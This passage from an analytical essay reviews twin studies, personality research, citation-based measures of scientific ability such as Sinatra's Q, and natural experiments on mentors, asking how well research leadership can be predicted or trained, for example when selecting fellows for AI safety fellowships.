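| High family status | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Low parental support | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| High parental support | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Low conflict with parents | 0.13 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 0.07 |
| High conflict with parents | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The model's figures describe more extreme families than the group averages do, so the last two columns are not quite comparable. Even so, the result for family status looks doubtful. The model includes no shared environment, so it implies that identical twins from high-status families should hardly resemble each other. Their actual correlation was 0.40, about twice that of identical twins from low-status families.

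The results for conflict fit the model better, although the groups are so small that Falconer's formula gives one impossible value, below zero, and another higher than the identical twins' correlation. Zhang and colleagues call for larger samples. Their idea that heritability depends on the environment is reasonable, but their percentages are not reliable.

They also found that none of the three measures correlated with holding leadership posts, so men from supportive or high-status families had not become managers noticeably more often. So even if genes did matter less in those families, it would not follow that a better adolescence produces more leaders.

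### Why heritability does not show that training fails

If a course improved every twin's judgment equally, Falconer's formula would give the same heritability before and after it, because the differences between twins would not change. Twin studies also cannot detect the effect of an environment that nobody in the sample experienced. The Minnesota men got whatever training their employers offered. If none of them spent five years defending their choice of projects to a demanding supervisor, the study could not measure the effect of doing so. Arvey and colleagues write that genetic influence on a trait does not make it unchangeable.

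People who favor training make a similar mistake when they treat the nongenetic 70 percent as room for improvement. That 70 percent includes measurement error. Arvey and colleagues put the reliability of their measure at 0.55, which they call a conservative estimate. If that figure is right, as much as 45 of the 70 percentage points could be error, leaving 25 for real differences in experience. Some of those differences would be due to luck, such as having a boss who retired at the right moment.

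The same correction also raises the genetic share. If only 55 percent of the measured variation is real, the 30 percentage points attributed to genes make up more than half of it. Better measurement could therefore make holding a leadership post look considerably more heritable without changing the case for or against training.

*A sociogenomic perspective on neuroscience in organizational behavior*, a review of this research, offers more direct evidence for experience, reporting that work experience accounts for 17 percent of the variation in who holds leadership roles, independently of genes. But employers often give useful experience to people they already plan to promote, so experience may be a sign of promise as well as a cause of advancement.

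Arvey and colleagues suggest a much better test, in which one twin goes through a leadership program and the other serves as a comparison. Using identical twins would make the groups very similar at the start, but the gain over assigning unrelated people by lottery would be modest. If identical twins correlate at about 0.3 on the outcome, comparing within pairs reduces the number of people needed by about 30 percent, which is unlikely to be worth the trouble of finding hundreds of twins who want the same training.

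### Personality and intelligence

Any genetic influence on becoming a manager must be indirect. Arvey and colleagues looked at two personality traits that the men had reported six years earlier. People high in social potency are forceful and persuasive and like to take charge, and people high in achievement work long hours and persist where others give up. Of the genetic influence on holding leadership posts, about 24 percent overlapped with the genetic influence on social potency and 42 percent with that on achievement. Arvey and colleagues could not establish whether the traits caused the promotions, but forceful, hardworking people would plausibly seek leadership posts and get them.

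Most other research on personality and leadership uses the five-factor model, which describes people by their extraversion, conscientiousness, openness to experience, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions). *Personality and leadership* (Judge, Bono and colleagues, 2002) pooled 222 correlations from 73 samples. Leadership correlated at 0.31 with extraversion, 0.28 with conscientiousness, 0.24 with openness and −0.24 with neuroticism. All five traits together correlated at 0.48 with leadership and accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in it.

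That figure combines leadership emergence with leadership effectiveness. When Judge and colleagues separated the two, the combined correlation was 0.53 for emergence and 0.39 for effectiveness, or 28 and 15 percent of the variation. Personality therefore predicts who will become a leader better than it predicts who will lead well. Extraversion was the most consistent predictor of both.

Even the 15 percent may be too high for research. Studies of effectiveness usually rely on ratings by supervisors or subordinates, who may just enjoy working for someone outgoing. A PI's students can judge whether she is clear and fair much better than they can judge whether she has spent three years on the wrong problem.

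Intelligence is a weaker predictor of leadership than the five traits combined. Judge, Colbert and Ilies pooled 151 samples in *Intelligence and leadership* (2004) and found a correlation of 0.27, which accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in leadership. Zhang and colleagues quote a correlation of 0.25 from the same meta-analysis for written intelligence tests and leadership emergence alone. Judge, Colbert and Ilies found a stronger correlation when studies measured how intelligent other people thought someone was. Seeming clever may help a person get chosen as a leader, or people may assume that whoever is in charge is clever.

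Intelligence may still matter in research despite these low correlations. Most of the people in these samples were not scientists, and a PI who cannot follow the technical argument will make bad choices. But nearly everyone who might run a laboratory has already been selected for academic ability over several years, so their remaining differences in intelligence are smaller and probably predict less.

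Later meta-analyses give more reason for caution in applying these averages to laboratories. Hoffman, Woehr and colleagues (2011), in *Great man or great myth*, found that the relationship between personal characteristics and effective leadership varies with the leader's level, the type of organization and how researchers measure both. In newer data from many countries, with more than 42,000 people in the effectiveness samples, personality predicted effectiveness more strongly in societies that value interdependence within groups.

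DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) found that leaders' behavior, such as how clearly they organize work and how much concern they show for their staff, explained more of the variation in their effectiveness than their traits did. This is mildly encouraging for training, because a course can teach a PI to hold regular project reviews more easily than it can make her extraverted. But people with certain traits may find the useful behavior easier to keep up.

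### Personality and early ability in scientists

Research on scientists is closer to the question, although it measures creative achievement more often than leadership. Gregory Feist's 1998 paper *A Meta-Analysis of Personality in Scientific and Artistic Creativity* compared scientists with nonscientists and more creative scientists with less creative ones. Creative people in general were more open to experience, self-confident, ambitious, dominant and impulsive than others, and more willing to doubt accepted norms. They were also more introverted and more hostile.

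This result complicates selecting research leaders with a personality test. The studies of managers point to outgoing people, while Feist's point to self-assured people who often prefer to be alone. A PI needs some of both. She has to choose a problem that her colleagues think is foolish and notice when the student working on it is miserable. The hostility that may accompany original ideas could make her very bad at noticing the student's misery.

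Feist's comparisons also leave open whether personality or success came first. Most of the people he calls creative had already succeeded, and success makes people more confident. A scientist whose unpopular idea turned out to be right has good reason to doubt accepted opinion next time. Measuring people before their careers begin avoids this problem.

The best-known attempt is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley started at Johns Hopkins University in 1971. It identified children of about 12 who did exceptionally well on the SAT, an American college admissions test for students several years older, and has followed them through their careers. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) tracked 1,586 participants, all in the top 1 percent for mathematical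 ability, for more than 25 years. Even within that group, those with higher scores were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This held among people with the same level of degree, so the higher scorers were not ahead merely because more of them had earned doctorates.

This is good evidence that some of the differences behind scientific achievement are visible by age 13. It also counts against the common idea that ability stops mattering above some threshold. But a single patent or paper is a modest achievement, and people can produce one without directing anyone else's work. A junior researcher can publish for years on problems that somebody else chose.

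The same project has produced evidence that education matters too. In a 2013 study, Park, Lubinski and Benbow matched participants who had skipped a grade with similar participants who had not. The grade skippers were more likely to earn advanced degrees in science and technology, published earlier, and had more citations by age 50. Matching can't remove every difference, and children whose schools let them skip a grade may have been more driven to begin with. But if even part of the gap comes from faster schooling, high early ability alone does not determine how a scientific career will go.

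### Why a supervisory post is a weak stand-in for research judgment

None of the twin or genetic studies described here measured research leadership, and very few of their participants were probably research leaders. In Arvey and colleagues' sample, 2.8 percent of respondents (about 18 men out of 646) had a PhD or a degree in law or medicine. More than a third worked in production, construction, maintenance or similar jobs.

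The measures are also a bad fit for science. Song and colleagues counted people as leaders if their occupation was classed as managerial in the official British classification. That classification normally places university professors among teaching professionals, so a professor who directs twenty researchers would not count as a leader, but the manager of a small shop would. Consistent with this, the genetic influences on holding a leadership position overlapped far more with those on income (a genetic correlation of 0.53) than with those on education (0.18).

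A better list of posts would solve only part of the problem. To become a PI, a researcher must want the job, win over a hiring committee, and stay in the field through years of insecure work. Genes could affect any of these through ambition or tolerance of risk without affecting how well they choose research questions. The heritability of judgment might therefore be well above or below 30 percent.

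Some twin studies have measured how people lead instead of which posts they hold. Arvey and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave a leadership-style questionnaire to 183 identical and 64 fraternal pairs. Genes accounted for 59 percent of the variation in transformational leadership, which means leading by inspiring people, and 48 percent in transactional leadership, which relies more on rewards and correction. But the twins rated themselves, and someone can sincerely report that he inspires people when his staff would disagree. *Do leadership role occupancy and transformational leadership share the same genetic and environmental influences?* (2012) describes a study of 196 pairs of female twins in which genes accounted for 78 percent of the overlap between transformational leadership and holding leadership posts. This does not mean that either one is 78 percent genetic.

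A twin study of real research leaders would be very hard to do. If one adult in 500 heads a research group (an invented figure), even the 12,112 Swedish twins would include only about 24 leaders, and most of their twins would do something else. Researchers could instead recruit twins with scientific training and test their research choices, such as picking the more promising of two next steps for a project. This would give them a usable sample much sooner, but they would first have to show that people who do well on the test go on to choose better research.

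## What publication records show about stable differences between scientists

Few of the people in the twin studies were scientists. Publication records show what thousands of scientists produced over decades, so they are much better for looking for lasting differences in research ability. But they reflect a PI's decisions only indirectly, through finished papers and their citations.

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues used publication records to separate a scientist's lasting advantage from luck. They started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. Their main results come from the 2,887 with careers of at least 20 years, at least ten papers, and at least one paper every five years. They found similar patterns in 24,630 careers from six other fields, including biology and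 economics.

### How the model separates Q from luck

Sinatra and colleagues measured a paper's impact by the citations it received in its first ten years (c). In their model, a scientist picks a project whose potential (p) is a matter of luck, then multiplies that potential by a personal factor (Q) that stays the same for her whole career:

c = Q × p

Taking natural logarithms turns this into a sum, ln c = ln Q + ln p. Over many papers, good and bad luck tend to cancel, so the average of ln p approaches its general average, which Sinatra and colleagues estimated at 0.92. Subtracting that from the average of ln c leaves the scientist's own part:

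ln Q = average of ln c − 0.92

Here are two invented scientists with five papers each.

| | Citations after ten years | Total | Average of ln c | ln Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10, 20, 20, 30, 40 | 120 | 3.08 | 2.16 | 8.6 |
| Ben | 2, 2, 3, 3, 110 | 120 | 1.66 | 0.74 | 2.1 |

Ana and Ben have the same total, but Ana's Q is about four times Ben's because logarithms shrink the effect of one big success. Shrinking that effect suits Sinatra and colleagues' aim of measuring sustained success, but it makes Q a questionable measure of leadership judgment, since Ben may have deliberately chosen risky projects, one of which opened a new field. Five papers are also far too few for a good estimate of Q, because luck alone would typically move either figure by a factor of about 1.5.

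Q also combines skill at choosing projects with skill at executing them. In the model, everyone draws projects from the same pool, so Ana's Q would double if she consistently picked problems that were twice as promising, or if she carried out ordinary projects twice as well. Research taste, if it exists, is part of Q, but nobody can say how large a part. Some of it may also be in p, the luck term, which would include the difference between a PI's one brilliant choice and four poor ones.

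Luck accounts for more of the variation in citations than Q does. Based on the variances Sinatra and colleagues report, differences in Q account for about 18 percent of the variation in log citations between papers (0.21 out of 1.14). A paper gets about 1.6 times the typical number of citations if the scientist is one standard deviation above average in Q, and about 2.6 times if the project is one standard deviation above average in luck.

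Differences in Q still add up over a career. A physicist with a Q of about 1.2 has to write at least 100 papers before she can expect her best one to reach 30 citations. With the same number of papers, a physicist with a Q of 10 can expect her best to reach 250. Sinatra and colleagues also found that ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations or number of papers.

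### The best paper can come at any time

Sinatra and colleagues' main finding, the random-impact rule, is that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to be her first, her last, or any paper in between. Most scientists publish that paper in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because they publish the most papers then. When Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each scientist's papers and kept the publication dates fixed, the shuffled careers looked the same as the real ones.

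This is some evidence against the view that judgment is mostly learned. If twenty years of choosing projects made physicists much better at choosing them, their later papers should be better and their best paper should tend to come late.

Scientists may improve even if their publication records look stable. A student's first papers often rest on her supervisor's choice of problem, so the early part of her record may reflect the supervisor's judgment and the later part her own. Her record could then stay level even if she learned a great deal, because she had only caught up with her supervisor. The sample may also hide some improvement, because it contains only scientists whose careers lasted 20 years. Sinatra and colleagues found that scientists with better-cited early papers were slightly more likely to stay in academia. Some of those who stayed had been lucky early on, and their citations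 should have fallen later unless something else, such as growing skill, made up for it.

The best reply is that PIs learn very slowly from the outcomes of their own projects. The random-impact rule is good evidence that ordinary experience doesn't reliably lead to better-cited papers. It is weak evidence about what deliberate practice with a good mentor could do, because nothing suggests that many of these physicists had such practice.

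Researchers have found the rule, or something close to it, in other settings. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) examined 12,270 careers of people who write free software packages and found that the timing of their biggest hit was nearly random, with a slight lean toward early work. Moving the biggest hit to a different tenth of the career in about 2 percent of cases would have removed the lean. *Team careers in science* (2024) reports that a lasting team's most cited paper can also come at almost any point, although average impact was higher in the first half of a team's life.

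*Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) measured how innovative papers were instead of how often they were cited, and the result was different. Innovation peaked earlier in scientists' careers than chance would predict. If innovation is closer than citations to what a field wants from its research leaders, years of experience may be an even weaker reason to choose someone than the citation data suggest.

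### How stable is Q?

To test whether Q changes, Sinatra and colleagues took 823 scientists with at least 50 papers and calculated Q separately for the first and second halves of each scientist's papers. For 95.1 percent of them, the difference between the two values was within the range that chance would produce.

That range is wide, however. For a scientist with 50 papers, each half contains 25, and the model's figure for luck implies that her Q would have to rise by about 70 percent for the change to stand out clearly. A PI whose papers became 30 percent better would therefore usually appear unchanged. An improvement shared by all 823 scientists would be much easier to detect, because luck mostly cancels in the average of so many people. Sinatra and colleagues saw no systematic rise or fall in Q over long careers. This is evidence against a large general improvement, but many scientists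 could still have improved while others got worse.

Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from each scientist's first 20 papers and used it to forecast the scientist's h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. By the 40th paper, 71 percent of scientists were within two standard deviations of the forecast, compared with the roughly 95 percent expected if the errors followed a bell curve and the forecast allowed for all of them. This suggests that either 20 papers give a poor estimate of Q or Q changes more than the model assumes.

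An estimate of Q is quite likely to be poor. Sinatra and colleagues report an error below 10 percent after 20 papers, but the spread of luck in their model implies a typical error of more than 20 percent, so they may be defining error differently. By the same arithmetic, the estimate's reliability is about 0.82 with 20 papers and about 0.53 with five. Many people applying for their first leadership post have closer to five, so even if Q never changed, a selector could not measure it well when she most needed it.

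### What else Q may contain

Q could be stable without being innate. A physicist who trained and works at famous universities, in a large and fashionable subfield, may collect more citations throughout her career without having better judgment than anyone else. Sinatra and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how Q depends on education, institution, field or gender, and that the mathematics would be the same if Q reflected such things. In Northeastern University's *New study*, Sinatra describes Q as a measure of "how the scientific community perceives an individual's output" and says it does not measure a scientist's quality.

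Q may partly reflect training. A student who learns from her doctoral supervisor how to choose good problems may have a high, stable Q from her first paper, just as she might if the ability were innate. Data that begin with the first publication can't distinguish these cases, which is why evidence about mentors from natural experiments matters so much.

Collaborators could also explain differences in Q. Sinatra and colleagues checked this by leaving out individual coauthors, and Q hardly changed. A single brilliant colleague is therefore unlikely to explain a high Q, but the check doesn't rule out the benefit of a strong department, where any one colleague is replaceable.

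The most radical criticism is that Q might mostly reflect reputation. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated careers in which talent plays no role. A thousand scientists publish 25 papers each and receive their first citations at random. After that, most new citations are copied from existing ones, and citations to scientists who already have many are more likely to be copied. In over half of his simulations, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers. If every paper had drawn its citations independently, the chance would have been about 0.2 percent. The simulated careers also broadly resembled the real ones that Sinatra and colleagues studied.

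Simkin shows that lasting differences in citations can arise without lasting differences in ability, but not that they did. His simulated scientists publish all their papers at the start, so he never tests whether his explanation fits the random-impact rule. Reputation grows over a real career, so if it were the main cause of citations, later papers should be cited more than early ones. Simkin also accepts that citations carry some information about quality. Winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honors in mathematics, are far more common among highly cited mathematicians than expected by chance, although most of them are missing from the list of top-cited scientists he checked.

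Sinatra and colleagues compared their Q model with one in which scientists differ only in how many papers they write. Simkin also argues that they miscalculated one of the second model's predictions. In his simulated data, the Q model still fits better after the correction, but by much less.

### From junior author to group head

For research leadership, the most useful test would compare a scientist's Q before and after they stop working on other people's projects and start directing a group. If Q stayed the same, it would probably reflect something useful in both jobs.

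Sinatra and colleagues don't report this test. Their comparison of early and late papers comes close, but it splits careers by number of papers. Suppose a physicist writes 60 papers and becomes a PI after the 12th. The first half of her record contains 12 papers from her junior years and 18 from her years as a PI, so a change at the transition would be heavily diluted. Her papers as a PI also depend on her students' skill as well as her own. Petersen and colleagues (2013), in *Reputation and Impact in Academic Careers*, warned that universities could misuse career metrics without a better understanding of the path from apprentice to group leader.

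*Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) examined a later transition, the award of tenure (a permanent academic post), by comparing faculty members around the year they received it with several other groups of scientists. The random-impact rule held in every group except the tenure sample. This suggests that career structure can affect when people do their most cited work, perhaps by changing how much risk they can take. But many academics run a laboratory for years before they get tenure, so the study doesn't test the effect of becoming a PI either.

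A better study would compare the papers scientists wrote as junior first authors with those they later wrote as senior authors, after adjusting for their former supervisors' records. A strong correlation would support selecting leaders by their early work, while a weak one would suggest that leading research takes something early papers don't reveal, as Benson, Li and Shue found with sales managers.

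It is easier to predict which scientists will become principal investigators (PIs) than which will do the job well. In *Publication metrics and success on the academic job market*, Van Dijk, Manor and Carey (2014) used machine learning on the records of more than 25,000 biomedical scientists to predict who would become a PI. The best predictors included the number of papers, the prestige of the journals, and how many papers received more citations than was normal for their journal. Gender and university rank also mattered. According to The Scientist's *Can Publication Records Predict Future PIs?*, the model's accuracy score was 0.83, meaning it would score a randomly chosen future PI above a randomly chosen other scientist 83 percent of the time.

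Hiring committees read the same publication records that the model uses. Carey told Nature that, in his experience, they care mainly about how many papers candidates have and whether they have funding. A model can predict such committees' choices very well even if the people they choose turn out to be poor leaders. Nature also pointed out that a PI, as the model defines the term, does not necessarily head a laboratory. Van Dijk and colleagues' result is therefore about leadership emergence, and the influence of gender is a good reason not to treat emergence as merit.

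### Hot streaks

A constant Q implies that a scientist's good papers should be scattered through her career. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that they cluster. Among 20,040 scientists, the two most cited papers of a career appeared back to back 1.57 times as often as expected by chance. *Mid-career pitfall of consecutive success in science* (2024) found the same clustering.

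Liu and colleagues explained why good papers cluster with a model in which a scientist works at her usual level, rises to a higher level for a while, and then falls back. About 90 percent of the scientists had at least one such hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks lasted a median of 4.8 years and began at random points, so the random-impact rule can hold despite the clustering. Scientists did not publish more during a streak, but their papers received more citations.

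Sinatra and colleagues' stability test could easily have missed such a streak. If a scientist with 50 papers had a streak covering ten of them, all in the second half, and those ten got twice her usual citations (an invented figure), her Q for that half would rise by about 32 percent, well within the range of chance.

Hot streaks are hard for either side of the dispute to explain, because a fixed trait would not make the quality of someone's work jump for five years, and a lasting improvement in judgment would not disappear afterward. A temporary cause, such as a rich topic, an unusually good student or a generous grant, fits better. Liu and colleagues tested several shapes that a streak might take under different causes and did not settle on one. Whatever the cause, a hiring committee will tend to expect too much of a scientist it hires during a streak and may expect too little of one it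 meets beforehand.

In *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers*, a later study of the same number of scientists, Liu, Dehmamy and colleagues (2021) asked what people were doing before their streaks began. They sorted each scientist's papers into topics and measured how widely she spread her work, on a scale from 0 to 1. A scientist with ten papers scores 0 if they are all on one topic, 0.30 if they are split equally between two topics, and 1 if each is on a different topic.

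Scientists tended to spread their work more widely than usual before a hot streak and to concentrate it during one. When exploration was followed by focus, the chance that a streak began was 19.2 percent above the baseline. If the baseline were 10 percent, the chance would rise to about 12 percent. The chance was below the baseline when scientists explored without then focusing, or focused without having explored. Scientists also worked in smaller teams before the streak and larger ones during it.

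The topic these scientists later pursued was usually not the most recent, most cited or most popular of those they had explored. Publication records rarely come this close to showing research taste, because the scientists had several options and did not simply choose what was popular.

Liu and colleagues found that even people who normally stick to one topic explored more before their streak, so a supervisor could encourage scientists to explore and then focus. But scientists may focus because exploring has already led them to a good topic. A scientist who has found nothing will keep exploring, and telling her to focus would not give her a topic worth focusing on. To follow the strategy, she would still need to recognize a good topic, which is the judgment it was supposed to replace.

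### Moving to a new topic

Hill and colleagues (2025) found that the further scientists move from their previous work, the less impact their papers tend to have. They call this the pivot penalty. It suggests that much of a scientist's judgment depends on knowing a particular field, as Kahneman and Klein's idea of fractionated expertise would predict. If judgment transferred easily between topics, a good scientist should lose little by moving. But scientists who move also leave behind their reputation and contacts, so their papers might be just as good and still get fewer citations.

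*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) helps separate these explanations by studying applicants to doctoral programs, who have little reputation to lose. Applicants changing discipline were less likely to be admitted. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage, which suggests that much of it came from the admissions committee's doubts. But those who enrolled were also less likely to graduate, and no more likely to produce exceptional work, so some of them probably lacked knowledge or preparation that their classmates had. Similarly, an AI safety fellowship applicant's record in another field may overstate how well she will choose problems in AI safety, at least at first.

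Staying with the same topic can be worse when the field changes. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied machine learning researchers during the rise of deep learning and found that those who persisted with their old topics suffered a penalty that grew gradually over the decade. A researcher who had done well by staying with one subject could keep doing so and slowly fall behind, and her earlier record would have been a poor guide to whether she would notice in time.

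## Natural experiments on mentors and training environments

A scientist whose papers do well from the start may be talented, or she may have had an excellent doctoral supervisor. Comparing the students of famous and obscure supervisors doesn't easily separate these explanations, because strong students look for strong supervisors, who in turn take the strongest applicants.

Nobel laureates are the best-known example. In *Scientific Elite* (1977), the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman examined the 92 laureates who had done their prizewinning work in the United States by 1972. Of these, 48 had worked under an older laureate as students, postdoctoral researchers or junior collaborators. Many told her that, more than facts or techniques, they had picked up standards of work and a sense of which problems mattered, which is close to a description of research taste. But they had chosen their mentors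 with care, and their mentors had chosen them, so some might have won the prize wherever they trained. Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?* describes newer research with the same pattern across many prizes and the same problem.

Selection can account for most or all of an apparent mentor effect. In *Fast Track or Failure*, van Ours and Ridder studied economics doctoral students at three Dutch universities and found that those with productive supervisors were more likely to finish, apparently because these supervisors attracted and selected better students. Van Ours and Ridder found no evidence that supervision by an active researcher helped in itself.

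*Dissertation Paths* (Angrist and Diederichs, 2025) found that students of prolific advisors at eight elite economics programs published more. It then compared the total research output of whole schools. A school's total should rise when prolific advisors do more of the advising if they improve their students, but should not change if they only attract the best ones. The evidence for an effect of advisors was much weaker in this comparison, though some remained when advisors were measured by their own research output.

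### Doctoral students whose professors disappeared

A better comparison uses cases where students gain or lose mentors for reasons unrelated to the students. In April 1933, the new Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most professors. By the end of 1934, German universities had lost 18 percent of their mathematics professors. Those professors had accounted for 47 percent of the field's output in top journals, weighted by citations.

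Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the dismissals to estimate how much a department's professors matter to its doctoral students. His sample was the 690 people who earned a mathematics doctorate in Germany between 1923 and 1938. He measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' articles from 1925 to 1932, averaged across the professors still there. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors and Berlin lost 5 of 13, while 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

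Waldinger's method compares changes in student outcomes instead of levels. Suppose the share of students who later became professors fell from 30 to 15 percent in a department with dismissals, and from 15 to 12 percent in one without (these figures are invented). Something that affected all of Germany probably explains 3 points of the larger fall, and the other 12 are attributed to the dismissals. Each department is compared with its own past, so the result is not biased even if Göttingen's students were always better than Rostock's. Waldinger then related the changes in student outcomes to how much each department's quality had risen or fallen.

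| Outcome | All students | Estimated effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Had any lifetime citations | 30% | +16 points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

Each effect is more than half the average for all students, which is very large for something that happened during a few years of training. Such effects are also hard to explain if a mathematician's career depends only on the ability she arrives with.

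Students may have suffered from the upheaval of the dismissals rather than from the loss of good teachers. Waldinger's data partly address this, because in ten departments the dismissed professors had fewer citations than their colleagues, so average faculty quality rose even though students there also went through an upheaval. If the upheaval explained everything, student outcomes should not have followed faculty quality so closely. However, quality fell by more than half in only three departments (Berlin, Breslau and Göttingen), and anything else that went wrong there could distort the estimate.

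Some of the decline could also reflect weaker students. The average student in the sample changed university about once, and a talented student might well have avoided Göttingen after 1933. Waldinger's results did not change when he left out Jewish students, whom the regime was also driving from the universities, but this does not rule out an effect from other students moving.

The estimate is for a whole department, not one mentor. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reports that the students who suffered most had been working under highly cited professors, which suggests personal supervision mattered.

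### Doctors who went to the NIH instead of Vietnam

The Associate Training Program at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, was closer to a modern fellowship. It brought young doctors to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, to do research for two or three years. During the Vietnam War, this also counted as military service, so many doctors applied who would otherwise have gone straight into practice.

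*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2020) follows the careers of 3,075 men who reached the program's interview stage between 1965 and 1975. It compares the 1,929 who attended with the 1,146 who did not. The comparison was possible only because an archivist found the unsuccessful applicants' index cards in 2015.

The draft changed who applied, but the NIH still chose whom to accept. Azoulay and colleagues considered using the draft lottery, which ranked men by birth date, as a source of random variation, but whether a man's number was called did not predict whether he attended. So they had to adjust for differences between the men who attended and those who did not.

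Azoulay and colleagues did this by weighting the applicants. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of applicants with two publications attended, and 50 percent of those with none. Each attendee with two publications then gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25, and each nonattendee with two publications gets 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. Applicants with no publications get a weight of 2 in both groups. After weighting, the two groups contain the same mix of published and unpublished men. The actual weights were based on publications, medical school, planned hospital, doctoral degrees and membership of an honor society. A second set of weights adjusted for men who left research after training.

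| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | +17 points |
| Publications over the career | 77.8 | 37.3 | +68% |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7% | 2.2% | Odds 1.77 times as high |

"Elite" here means a Nobel Prize, election to the National Academies, an appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, or a prestigious extended NIH grant. If 2.2 percent of untrained men would have elite careers, then about 3.8 percent of trained men would, given odds 1.77 times as high. Selection on recorded traits therefore explains much of the raw gap in elite careers, but only about a quarter of the gap in first jobs.

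Azoulay and colleagues also counted how many of the junior researchers each man later trained won a major NIH grant of their own. Attendees averaged 0.76 such trainees and nonattendees 0.21, before any adjustment. This count is among the closest measures of research leadership in this literature, although a man with a large laboratory has more trainees to count and can attract better ones.

The interviewers may have seen promise that the records do not show. They favored applicants with publications, and attendees had applied to more of the NIH's institutes (3.9 on average, compared with 2.9), which may reflect a keener interest in research. But Donald Fredrickson, who helped select associates, recalled that very few applicants had done any research and that choosing between them was extremely difficult. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize, thought he got his place because he had studied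 literature; his interviewer's wife was a poet who complained that her husband's colleagues seldom talked about books.

Azoulay and colleagues also calculated that, to erase the effect, hidden selection would have to matter considerably more than everything they had recorded. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the records are thin for people so early in their careers.

Among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, the effect on publications was at least as large as in the whole sample. This is particularly relevant to fellowships. MATS has preferred applicants who are already close to being capable researchers, but the NIH program seems to have helped doctors with little or no research experience just as much. These men were still excellent medical students who had passed a first screening, so the study doesn't show what the program would have done for average ones.

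The program gave associates many chances to exercise judgment. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate who worked at the NIH, thought it important that they choose their own problems instead of assisting with their supervisor's. They also took evening courses in basic science and could ask experts down the corridor about almost any technique. One track, for staff associates, added training in research administration. Its alumni had slightly weaker records afterward than alumni of the other two tracks, though the groups may have differed when they entered.

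Men who stayed three years published 106 percent more over their careers than nonattendees, and those who stayed two years published 49 percent more. The men who stayed a third year may have learned more, but their supervisors knew them well by then and probably kept the best.

The effect on publications was smaller for men who applied near the end of the war. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that good research training had become available elsewhere, so men who did not attend were doing better. If so, a program's effect depends on what its rejected applicants do instead, and a new fellowship could have a larger effect in a field with few good supervisors than in an established one.

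### Mentors who had not yet won their prizes

Natural experiments like these are rare, so most researchers compare students with similar records instead. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, assembled data on nearly 40,000 scientists and 1,167,518 papers in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They compared protégés of mentors who later won a scientific prize with similar protégés of similar mentors who never won one. Using future winners helped because students could not have chosen a mentor for a prize that had not yet been awarded.

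Protégés of future prizewinners were two to four times as likely to win a prize themselves, join the National Academy of Sciences or become one of the most cited people in their field. Chemistry World defines "most cited" as the top 25 percent, which includes many researchers who are not stars. Prizes and Academy membership are rare, so even a fourfold increase leaves most protégés without them.

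A student may still have recognized an exceptional mentor before any prize committee did. A student who is good at judging scientists may also be good at judging problems, and matching can only account for what the records contain. The mentor's prize could also help the student's career. Prizewinners often nominate people for other prizes, and members of the National Academy elect new members, so some protégés may owe their success more to advocacy than to training.

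Roberta Sinatra, whose work on Q appears earlier, raised a different objection in Chemistry World: the data leave out mentees who quit science. If prizewinning mentors drive away more of their students, those who remain will look better even if the mentoring did nothing for them.

### Large groups and small groups

In *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan et al., 2022), Sinatra and her colleagues then examined the people who leave academia. They combined family trees of mentors and mentees with publication records for 309,654 scientists in chemistry, neuroscience and physics. A mentee's group was everyone the same mentor trained within five years of that mentee's graduation. Big groups were the largest quarter in each year, and small groups the smallest quarter. A mentee "survived" if she trained at least one mentee of her own within 25 years.

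Mentees from big groups were much less likely to survive in academia. For physics in 1990, Physics World reports that 33 percent of mentees from big groups survived, compared with 61 percent from small groups. However, the survivors from big groups were cited more and trained more people. The published version, *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (2025), reaches the same conclusion, although its title describes mentees as thriving in big groups instead of small ones.

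Harsher filtering could produce this result even if big groups don't provide better training to the students who stay. Suppose both kinds of group start with equally able students, ability follows a bell curve, and the most able always stay. If 61 percent stay in small groups and 33 percent in big ones, those who stay in big groups will be almost half a standard deviation more able on average. In reality, people leave for many reasons besides ability, so the difference would be smaller.

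Xing and colleagues matched mentees on factors such as the mentor's productivity and the mentee's own early publications, and the pattern mostly held. Matching does not solve the filtering problem, because group size affects which mentees remain in the sample. Adjusting for early publications may also hide part of a good mentor's effect, since helping students publish is part of the job.

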